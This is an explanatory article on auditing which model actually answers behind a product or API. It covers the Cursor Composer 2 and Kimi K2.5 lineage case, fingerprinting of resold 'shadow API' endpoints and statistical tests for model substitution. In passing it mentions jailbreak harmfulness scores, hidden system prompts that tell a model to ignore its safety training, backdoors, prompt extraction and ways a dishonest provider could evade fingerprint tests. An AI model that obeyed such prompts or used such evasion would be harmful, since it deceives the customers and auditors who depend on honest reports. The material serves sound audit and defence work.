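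A developer who posts on X as Fynn found out within hours. As VentureBeat reports, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and displays what passes through it. One request asked for a model with this identifier:

accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Anysphere makes Cursor. "Kimi-k2p5" points to Kimi K2.5, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. "RL" usually stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. "0317" may be a date, March 17, two days before the launch.

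Cursor soon blocked this kind of interception, as it had done for its previous model, Composer 1.5. It also confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

Moonshot congratulated Cursor on 20 March in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

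That answered the charge of theft, but not whether Cursor had properly credited the model. Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with an added clause, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to "prominently display" the model's name in its interface. Willison (2026) traces the clause to Kimi K2, released in July 2025. The clause covers derivative works, so fine-tuning the model doesn't remove the obligation. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the requirement at first. It is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence, because Moonshot's statement doesn't mention the clause and the partnership may have had its own terms.

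Later in March, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explained that Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on Cursor's own code, coding knowledge and how efficiently they ran. The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### An identifier, a tokenizer and an admission

The identifier was good evidence because Cursor's software produced it for a practical purpose, and Cursor had no obvious reason to put a competitor's name in it. But it shows only which model name the software requested. A server can run any model under any name, and a deployer can easily change the name, as Fynn noted in the original post ("At least rename the model ID").

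A *tokenizer*, the component that cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, is harder to disguise. The model learns a separate set of numbers for each item in that vocabulary, so a company that swaps the tokenizer has to retrain the parts of the model that process input tokens and produce output tokens. Most fine-tuned models use the base model's tokenizer.

An auditor can often identify a chatbot's tokenizer from the token counts that providers report for billing. Suppose Kimi's tokenizer splits a string into 9 tokens and a rival's splits it into 14. The auditor sends a message with and without the string and subtracts the smaller count from the larger, which cancels out the tokens of any hidden system prompt. A difference of 9 is consistent with Kimi's tokenizer. If the counts keep matching over hundreds of rare names, code fragments and Chinese phrases, the chatbot and Kimi almost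 certainly share a tokenizer.

Even if Composer 2 and K2.5 have the same tokenizer, they may not share a base model. Developers sometimes reuse a public tokenizer for a model they train from scratch, and models from one company often share a tokenizer, so a match might point to Moonshot without singling out K2.5. A clear mismatch would be fairly strong evidence that Composer 2 is not an ordinary fine-tune of K2.5.

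Cursor's admission is the best evidence of the three. It went against the company's interest in looking like a lab that builds its own models, and Moonshot, which knew about the partnership, agreed with it. The "quarter" is less certain because it rests on Cursor's word. It also measures computing power, not how much of Kimi remains in Composer 2. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power on having the model attempt tasks, before any of its parameters change.

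A careful deployer could have kept all of this from the public by renaming the model, withholding exact token counts and declining to comment. It would not have needed to replace the tokenizer, which is much more work, because users can't compare token counts they never see. An auditor would then have had to work from the model's answers.

### Testing ancestry from answers alone

A fine-tune tends to keep its parent's habits, including which word it picks when many would fit. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this tendency. Fingerprinting an endpoint usually means asking whether it serves a particular named model, whereas this test looks for a family resemblance that should survive further training. With a suspected parent in mind, an auditor would proceed as follows:

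1. Collect a few thousand unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". Sentences with an obvious ending are no use, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" the same way.
2. Give every sentence to the suspect model and record only the first token of its continuation.
3. Do the same with the suspected parent and with several *control models*, which have similar abilities but can't be the suspect's ancestors.
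4. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the parent and how often it agrees with each control.
5. Conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if their agreement is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with every control.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves that one model was built from another. Among the smaller base models Nikolić and colleagues examined, pairs agreed on 33% of sentences on average, but two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64%.

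Say that Composer 2 agreed with Kimi K2.5 on 54% of 3,000 sentences and with the closest control on 38%. These figures are invented, but they show how the last step works. If μ is the first share, μ₁ the second, p their average and T the number of sentences, the standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (μ − μ₁) / √(2p(1 − p) / T) = 0.16 / √(2 × 0.46 × 0.54 / 3,000) ≈ 12.4

Chance would very rarely produce a z above 3, so a gap this large needs another explanation. If the agreement with Kimi had been 39%, z would have been about 0.8, which could easily happen by chance. The test also requires stronger evidence when there are more controls, to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

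Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One had ten base models and 100 fine-tunes, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. The other had 57 base models and 383 parent-and-child pairs, all below 1 billion parameters. The researchers inferred some of those pairs from model names or similar weights, so the pairings are less reliable than in the first collection.

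The researchers mostly ran a harder version of the test, which had to pick the parent from all the base models or return no match. With 3,000 sentences, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct (*precision*), and it found the parents of 89% of the real fine-tunes in the first collection and 82% in the second (*recall*). When the researchers instead gave it one suspected parent, as in the Composer case, precision rose to almost 100%, though half of the pairs in that experiment were real matches.

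Using more sentences raised recall but slightly lowered precision, because the test began to detect similarities that had causes other than shared ancestry. The choice of controls mattered much more. With only four random controls, precision was 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, where the controls for a medical or coding model might not have included anything comparable. An auditor of Composer 2 would need other strong coding models as controls, because otherwise the test might attribute similarities in programming ability to shared ancestry.

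### Chat formats and heavy retraining

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) repeated the test and found it much less accurate when chat models received text in their usual chat format. The score is how often the test ranked a related pair above an unrelated one, so guessing would score 0.5. The test scored 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when chat models received the same text in the chat format. That format marks the text as a user's message, so a chat model may reply to an unfinished sentence instead of finishing it. Most commercial products only offer the chat format.

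Zhang and colleagues therefore use multiple-choice questions. Their method starts with 3,000 candidates and selects 40 that the parent consistently and confidently gets wrong, preferring wrong answers that an unrelated model seldom gives. It then asks the suspect these questions with the options in different orders. Shared correct answers would be weak evidence of a common origin, since many good models give them, but a shared set of unusual mistakes is hard to explain any other way.

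The method scored 0.967 across 770 pairs, 98 of them related, and found 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. It still worked when the researchers added system prompts, role-play or retrieved documents, which makes it promising for wrappers. It requires the parent's exact probabilities for each answer, but anyone with enough hardware can get those from a downloadable model like Kimi K2.5. A deployer who knew where the questions came from could train the model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test that, and they warn against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

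A suspect can also have several ancestors, for example if someone fine-tunes a fine-tune. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case. The auditor starts with a list of candidates, checks whether any is unusually close to the suspect, and if so moves the closest one to a second list. The auditor repeats this until no remaining candidate is unusually close. In an experiment with two real ancestors among 50 candidates, the second list contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average. But the second list can only include models the auditor thought to try.

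Composer 2 would have been difficult for any of these methods because Cursor trained it so much. Nikolić and colleagues name heavy fine-tuning as a likely cause of missed relationships, but they did not measure its effect separately. They expected it to be rare, since adapting a model normally takes a tiny fraction of the resources needed to train one from scratch. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as had gone into its base. Composer 2 also has 1.04 trillion parameters, while the largest model in their experiments had about 4 billion. A match with Kimi would still have been informative, but failing to find one would have been very weak evidence that Cursor had built the model itself.

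### Comparing weights

An auditor can identify the base model under a fine-tune more easily when the fine-tuned model's weights are available. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple method that measures how widely the numbers in each layer's attention matrices (the parts that relate words to one another) are spread around their average. The auditor can then compare how this spread changes from layer to layer in the fine-tuned model and in the suspected base model.

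*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of a model's hidden units, the small processing elements inside each layer. That order depends on the random numbers with which training begins, so unit 500 in one model would resemble unit 500 in another that started from different random numbers only by chance. In a fine-tune, though, unit 500 usually still resembles unit 500 in the parent. The test matches every unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checks whether the matched units tend to be in the same positions.

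They tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The models included Llemma, a mathematics model that its developers had trained on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as its ancestor Llama 2 was originally trained on. The researchers also measured how far the models' next-word probabilities diverged, but this was an unreliable sign of ancestry. CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, diverged from it more than two unrelated models did. This was a raw distance without the control comparisons that Nikolić and colleagues use, so the result doesn't refute their test, but it shows that further training can change a model's answers a lot while leaving clear traces of its ancestry in its weights.

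*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) supports the same conclusion with training data closer to Cursor's. It reports that several existing fingerprints could fail to identify a model's ancestry after further training on computer code, which is very different from the web text the model had started with. A fingerprint based on the model's random starting point still identified the right parent.

The exact version of Zhu and colleagues' test requires two models with the same architecture, and a deployer can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Their second version withstands shuffling and some changes of architecture, but it doesn't have the same mathematical guarantee against false alarms.

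Weight comparisons can also distinguish a fine-tune from a *distilled* model, which learns from another model's answers without inheriting its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) separates the two, but its score can't show which of two related models came first or who owns them. Answering those questions would require release dates and company records.

Cursor's customers couldn't apply any of these methods because they could use Composer 2 but not download it. An auditor with confidential access to its weights could have compared them with the public Kimi weights. Perhaps Fireworks, which ran copies of the model during its training, could have done so too. Such a comparison would disclose much less than publishing the weights, and it would be hard for a deployer to fake without giving the auditor a different model from the one it serves.

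### What the base reveals about the fine-tune

Knowing the base model gives an auditor some idea of which weaknesses to look for. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts developed against a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts developed against unrelated models. A method for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) also works better with the base model's weights. A customer who hires a company to fine-tune a specified model can check that the company used that model and that later updates are still based on it.

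The base is a much poorer guide to what the fine-tune does well. Cursor tested both models on its own benchmark and on two public ones:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, from Cursor engineers' real coding sessions | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Cursor measured these scores itself. Moonshot reported higher scores for Kimi on the public tests, and its score of 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual would almost eliminate the difference there. The gain on CursorBench is large, but Cursor designed that test around the same kind of work it trained the model to do.

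Cursor also rewarded Composer 2 for its coding style and communication, and penalised it for wasting effort on easy requests. During training, the model developed habits such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct them. Someone who knew only that the base model was Kimi K2.5 could not have predicted any of this.

The same would be true of the airline's help bot. If a lineage test showed it was a fine-tune of Kimi, the passenger still wouldn't know whether the extra training had taught it to push vouchers. But an auditor would know to use the original Kimi as the reference copy. If both models were given the same system prompt and refund policy and only the fine-tune recommended the voucher, the extra training would be the likely cause. This comparison works only for behaviour the auditor already suspects. Finding an objective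 nobody has thought to ask about requires a much deeper examination of the fine-tune.

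## Resold access to leading models: testing whether the named model answers

Cursor sold another company's model under its own name. A reseller of leading models could instead sell a different model under a famous name, and the buyer can't see which model writes the answers. Suppose the plugin company behind the airline's help bot buys "GPT-5" from a cheap reseller, which sends the requests to a different model. The airline would unknowingly give its passengers the wrong model name.

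Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited resellers of this kind, which they call *shadow APIs*. A shadow API sells access to leading models through its own accounts, doesn't document where it sends requests, and bypasses the developers' regional limits. Customers often have practical reasons to use one. For example, OpenAI doesn't offer direct API access in China, and some researchers can't afford official prices.

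### Seventeen resellers in 187 papers

The researchers began with code published with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that called commercial language models, and 21 of these used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same web addresses, which led to more papers and more resellers. In total, they found 17 services and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers.

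A swapped model can seriously undermine such a paper, because the paper draws conclusions about the model it names. Through Google's own API, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness under one *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. Through three resellers, the score was about 0.67. A safety researcher who used any of these resellers would have reported that Google's model was harder to misuse than it was.

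Individuals ran 15 of the 17 services without clearly identifying themselves, so a cheated customer would have had trouble finding anyone to hold responsible. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth, which they called A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public, and each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which gave 24 endpoints. The results don't extend to the other 14 services. Reseller E drew on more than 54 suppliers and openly labelled some of its routes as reverse-engineered or distilled. The researchers used only routes that E labelled as official, so they probably tested its best ones.

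### LLMmap: finding the nearest known model

*Fingerprinting* means identifying a model from its characteristic answers to chosen questions. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) describe the fingerprinting tool that the audit used. The tool sends a model eight questions, which they chose from about 50 candidates. The candidates included questions about the model's maker, harmful requests that most models refuse in their own wording, and sentences that mix several languages.

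Even a false answer makes a model easier to recognise if the model gives it reliably. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrongly identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi.

A small neural network converts the eight questions and answers into a *signature*, a list of 384 numbers. The network is trained to place signatures from the same model close together, even when the system prompts differ, and signatures from different models far apart. To identify an unknown endpoint, LLMmap computes the endpoint's signature and picks the model in its library with the nearest one.

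Pasquini and his co-authors tested the tool with system prompts, retrieved documents and randomness settings that were absent from its training data, so it suits wrappers better than most such tools. A version that chose among 42 known models was right 95.3% of the time. The version that compares signatures was right 91% of the time, or 81% for models added to the library after training. Zhang and colleagues extended the library to 60 models.

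### Model Equality Testing: comparing two sets of answers

The audit's other tool doesn't try to name a model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, repeatedly send the same prompts to an endpoint and a reference copy, and measure how far apart the two sets of answers are with the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reseller to the same prompt, and q and q′ are two answers from the official API. The function k scores how alike two answers are. The version that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token or character. E is the average over all prompts and pairs of answers.

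The formula measures how much more answers from the same source resemble each other than answers from different sources do. In an invented example, two reseller answers agree in 14 positions on average, two official answers agree in 12, and a reseller answer and an official answer agree in 9. The discrepancy is then 14 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both endpoints ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero.

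Small samples will rarely give a discrepancy of exactly zero, even from identical endpoints, so the auditor needs to know how large a discrepancy chance could produce. The auditor can estimate this by mixing all the answers to each prompt, dealing them at random into two new piles and recalculating the discrepancy, perhaps a thousand times. If the real discrepancy is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the endpoints are the same, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

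With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of five open models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were excerpts from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11 of the endpoints. The companies were established ones such as Amazon. A flag did not mean a company had swapped the model, since honest providers can also differ from one another.

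### What the audit found

LLMmap's nearest match was a different model from the one on sale at 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%):

| Sold as | Nearest match | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek-V3 | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
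| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E |

Three more endpoints (12.5%) matched the right model but were more than 1.25 times as far from its signature as the official API was.

The equality test rejected 40 of 66 comparisons on sets of maths, science and safety prompts. It rejected 19 of 22 comparisons for reseller A, 14 for H and 7 for E.

The most convincing case of substitution is GPT-4o-mini at reseller H, which charged 9% more than OpenAI. The nearest match was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and H's answers failed the equality test on both the maths and the science questions. H's accuracy also fell sharply on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 3.33% on AIME, against 14.44% for the official GPT-4o-mini. The two models were much closer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 42.93%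 and 44.61%, so a customer who compared only science scores could easily have missed the swap.

Other rows of the table fit less well with a cheating reseller. In four of the 11 mismatches, the nearest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale. A reseller that wanted to save money would not replace GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o. The reseller might have merged several products into one route for convenience, or LLMmap might have confused closely related models. The two mismatches for DeepSeek-Reasoner are also ambiguous. It is the thinking mode and DeepSeek-Chat the non-thinking mode, so a reseller could cause the mismatch by leaving a setting switched off.

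That leaves five mismatches with an older or much smaller model, and two of those five have a serious problem of their own.

### When the nearest match is not near

At resellers A and E, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, an open Chinese model with nine billion parameters. But they scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, and a model that small should have done far worse.

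Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tests. Their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B supports this when the claimed model is weak and the test consists of science questions, but not when the claimed model is one of the strongest then on sale and the test is competition maths.

The endpoints probably weren't running GLM-4-9B, or at least not for most requests. A nearest-match method always returns some model, even when the true one is missing from its library, and this library of 60 models left out many that a reseller could have used, including GPT-4.1. The distances also suggest a poor match. The official GPT-5 was 13.14 from its own signature, while the endpoints at A and E were 20.88 and 23.50 from GLM-4-9B's.

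The equality test still rejected both of these endpoints on maths and on science. The auditor can therefore report with some confidence that something about them was different, but not that they were running GLM-4-9B.

Pasquini and colleagues anticipated the problem and added a step that judges whether an endpoint is too far from every signature in the library to be any of those models. It was right about 82% of the time. LLMmap is also a poor replacement for the lineage tests that might have linked Composer 2 to Kimi. In an experiment in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap's nearest match was the correct parent for only 5 of 22 models.

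### A matching fingerprint and a failed exam

LLMmap correctly matched Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, although A's endpoint was one of the three that lay unusually far away. But the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, fell from 83.82% through Google's API to about 37% through each reseller. On a set of legal questions, it fell by 40 to 43 percentage points.

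The researchers guess that the resellers ran the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. That would explain the intact fingerprint, but it fits less well with the maths results. Competition maths scores should fall sharply if a model can't reason at length, yet the equality test found no difference between any of the three resellers and Google.

The three falls were also almost identical, to within a percentage point on MedQA. Three unrelated resellers are unlikely to have degraded the model by the same amount independently. They may have bought from the same supplier, or the requests may have differed in some way that affected all of them. The audit can't determine the cause, but a hospital that bought the model through any of these resellers would have got a much worse product than Google sold.

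Gemini-2.5-pro at reseller A shows even more clearly that passing a test doesn't guarantee equal performance. Its distance from the right signature was 18.04, the same as the official API's, and the equality test found no significant difference on AIME, but its AIME score was 40 percentage points lower. The equality test compares the wording of answers position by position, so two long maths solutions can look about as similar as any other pair even if they differ in a few decisive places.

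### How often a flag is right

To measure the tools' error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints. Three were labeled GPT-5, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner and ran those models. The other three had the same labels but ran GLM-4-9B, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat. LLMmap flagged correctly labeled endpoints in 3% of its decisions and missed substitutes in 5%. The equality test had a false-alarm rate of 4.67% and a miss rate of 18.67%.

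Chance can't explain the audit's main result of 11 mismatches among 24 resold endpoints. If all 24 had served the advertised model, a 3% false-alarm rate would have produced fewer than one mismatch on average.

The error rates don't directly give the chance that a particular flag is right. That also depends on how common cheating is. If c is the share of endpoints that cheat, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, then the share of flags that are right is

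c(1 − m) / (c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f)

Imagine an auditor who tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 100 (10%) cheat:

| | LLMmap | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating endpoints flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 81 |
| Honest endpoints flagged, out of 900 | 27 | 42 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 66% |
| Cheating endpoints that pass | 5 | 19 |

More than one in five of LLMmap's flags would be false, and about one in three of the equality test's. If 1% of endpoints cheated, 24% of LLMmap's flags would be right, compared with 97% if half of them cheated. A flag is therefore much more likely to be right about an anonymous discount reseller than about an established cloud company.

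Nobody knows what share of resellers cheat, because later audits also count flags rather than proven substitutions. *KBF* (2026), which compares endpoints on facts that a model barely knows, flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that matched or exceeded it, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, though their 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

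An auditor could require both tools to flag an endpoint before accusing anyone. In the example with 10% cheats, 98% of these double flags would be correct if the tools' mistakes were unrelated. But the mistakes are probably related, because an unusual setting or an extra instruction could cause both tools to raise a false flag.

The laboratory conditions also favored LLMmap. All three substitutes were in its library, so the check couldn't show how it performs when the model actually answering is not. The researchers had chosen the pairs to match what they found at the resellers, and real resellers can alter requests, which the honest test endpoints did not do.

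### Same model, different instructions

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a cheap test in which an auditor asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the tallies with stored tallies from the official model. The test separated 16 current models well, including close relatives from the same company, but harmless alterations can greatly raise the false-alarm rate.

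The researchers then kept the right model but changed its instructions or settings. When they asked for direct answers, lowercase answers or a particular data format, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of the audits. GPT-6-sol passed none when they gave it a persona or a long neutral introduction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, but that could still mean a false alarm in almost a third of them.

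LLMmap was trained to cope with changes like these, so its false-alarm rate may not rise as far. If it did reach 30%, only 26% of its flags would be correct in the example with 10% cheats. False alarms are the main difficulty for anyone checking a wrapper, because the deployer's own system prompt can trigger them.

The token counts on a bill can give a better hint of hidden instructions. Wu, Zhao and their co-authors sent identical requests to the resellers and to the official APIs. For one question that OpenAI counted as 36 input tokens, two resellers reported 4,416 and a third 4,418. In each case 4,224 of them were *cached*, which normally means the provider had already processed the same text in an earlier request. A hidden system prompt would produce this pattern, because it puts the same block of text before every question. A fourth reseller reported about 59,500 extra tokens for Claude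 Opus 5, and its answers mentioned disabled tools, as if a coding assistant's instructions came with every request.

But the reseller writes the bill and could be inflating it. At one of the resellers with large surpluses, the researchers were able to compare the bill with the account balance and found that customers were paying for the extra tokens, though this doesn't show whether any hidden text existed. An auditor who finds such a surplus has good reason to try prompt extraction. Extracting a long, detailed prompt of about the right length would make a counting error a much less likely explanation.

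### Partial substitution and recognised tests

A reseller can substitute another model for only some requests. Wu and colleagues simulated one that sent a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests to Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. Their test, which compares the number of correct answers to 25 questions, flagged this mixture in only 4% of simulations, a half-and-half mixture in 77.7%, and complete replacement in 100%.

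Miao and colleagues' method can also estimate the share of replaced answers if the auditor has reference tallies for the substitute model. When half the answers were replaced, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and three with 200. These results also came from simulations, which assumed that the reseller replaced answers at random.

A dishonest reseller would do better to recognise the test. LLMmap's questions are public and some are very odd, so the reseller could send them to the real model and everything else to a cheap one. Pasquini and colleagues tried a related defence, in which the service detected and replaced two kinds of revealing answer. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Accuracy recovered when they switched to other kinds of question, and even ordinary requests could identify a model if there were enough of them.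 An auditor should therefore keep some questions private and make them resemble normal traffic.

### How long a pass lasts

Resellers can change suppliers without telling anyone. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests after 11 to 18 days on 35 combinations of reseller and model. Two gained a flag and five lost one. Some of this was probably noise, since three of the five lost flags had rested on small differences. The researchers also didn't retest the official APIs against themselves, so they can't say how many flags would have changed even if the resellers had changed nothing.

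One change was too large to dismiss in that way. A reseller that charged the official price for GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than the official API in the first round, but in the second its accuracy was 25 percentage points lower. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. Part of the traffic may have been going to an older model. A customer who tested the service only once, before signing up, would have missed the drop.

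Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to mix a few test questions into their work every day or every few thousand requests, and to keep the raw answers so that others can check them later. An audit using Miao and colleagues' method takes 250 requests and costs only $0.003 to $0.048 on the four models they priced, once the auditor has stored the official tallies. The auditor also needs to renew those tallies, because the developer may update the official model.

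A bigger obstacle is that all of these tests need a reference copy, which for a closed model usually means access to the official API. Many people buy from shadow APIs because they can't use the official one. They would need a colleague in another country to collect the reference answers, and that colleague could often run the original experiment as well.

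## Twenty-six honest endpoints: telling substitution from ordinary variation

A reference copy is easier to get for an open model, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters and run the model. But many companies host the same open model in different ways, so an honest company's answers can differ measurably from those of the auditor's copy. An auditor with a very sensitive test may therefore accuse companies that have done nothing wrong.

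### How honest providers differ

Some differences between a model's answers begin with rounding. In a *BlockLock* (2026) experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-8B the same prompt repeatedly and always took the most probable next token, so the answer should never have changed. At the 280th step, a tiny numerical difference moved one token's score from 24.625 to 24.5. This swapped the top two tokens and changed the rest of the answer.

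The software that runs a model can also affect its performance. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) varied only this software, keeping the model, settings and hardware the same. A small DeepSeek model scored 78.47% on a set of maths problems with the reference software and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular alternative. Most of the gaps they found were much smaller, and some came from default settings that a provider could correct. Still, an auditor who saw a 16.6-percentage-point drop would probably suspect a cheaper model.

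Providers also choose the *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, and may add penalties that make it less likely to repeat words. Many use *quantization*, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. A provider can honestly serve an 8-bit version if it advertises it as one, but not if it advertises full precision.

These differences rule out the simplest check, comparing answers word for word. When Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of two open models, with randomness set to its minimum, the answers never matched exactly. Statistical tests can also be too strict. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that prompts endpoints for random numbers and short random strings. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which the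 researchers attribute to quantization and low-level software, not to different models.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The rank-based uniformity test, which *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* introduced in 2025, checks whether an endpoint's answers look like typical answers from the reference copy. An auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Choose 100 prompts from real conversations between people and ChatGPT.
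2. Send each prompt to the endpoint once and to the reference copy 100 times, with the same settings.
3. Score every answer. At each point in an answer, the reference copy can list all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the positions, in those lists, of the tokens that the answer actually used.
4. For each prompt, calculate the share of the 100 reference answers that scored lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. This share is the answer's rank.
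5. Check whether the 100 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, its answer is like one more draw from the reference copy and is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 100. A different model will often use words to which the reference copy assigns low probability, which moves the ranks towards 1.

The test measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. If n is the number of prompts and r₁ to rₙ are the ranks in ascending order, then

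ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th rank would fall if the ranks were perfectly even. With only four prompts, those positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² ≈ 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. Chance produces a value above roughly 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would flag the second set.

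The test asks ordinary questions, each once, so a dishonest provider would find it harder to recognise than the odd questions in LLMmap or the repeated prompts in Model Equality Testing.

The researchers varied the share of replaced answers from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three small models, but only 0.05 for 8-bit versions of two of those models, no better than the false-alarm rate. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

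The rank test was also less sensitive than Model Equality Testing to a trivial difference in output. Hugging Face's service dropped the space at the start of every answer from a Mistral model, which shifted every later character by one position. As a result, Model Equality Testing flagged the service in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, it flagged the service in 21% of trials. The rank test flagged the service in 19% of trials without that correction.

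At two other companies that each hosted a small Llama model, the rank test flagged a difference in more than 96% of trials. The test can't show whether the companies had quantized the model, changed a setting or replaced the model. The researchers consider the test's sensitivity to temperature changes an advantage. That makes sense if the customer chose a temperature and the provider ignored it, but it's a disadvantage if the auditor only wants to know whether the model is the right one.

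### Answers that stay improbable

*API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, describes a test for that narrower question. The test checks whether any reasonable configuration of the claimed model could have produced the endpoint's answers, rather than whether the endpoint matches one reference copy. Statisticians call this a *composite null hypothesis*.

The method relies on settings and substitution affecting answers differently. A higher temperature makes all of an endpoint's answers somewhat less predictable. But if the provider replaces one answer in ten, most answers stay normal and a few contain words that the claimed model would hardly ever choose.

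The auditor first runs the claimed model over each answer to see how surprising its tokens are. A token's *surprisal*, s, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal to expect at that point, H, and its variance, σ². For a whole answer at temperature T, the score is

z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where both sums run over all the tokens. Suppose the expected total surprisal is 40 and the bottom of the fraction is 5. An answer with a total of 43 scores 0.6, which is unremarkable, while one with a total of 58 scores 3.6.

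The auditor doesn't know the endpoint's real temperature, so the method tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that makes the answers' scores add up to nearly zero. This cancels most of the effect of the provider's settings. A few substituted answers barely change the fitted temperature. In one experiment, replacing 10% of the answers moved it from 0.498 to 0.567.

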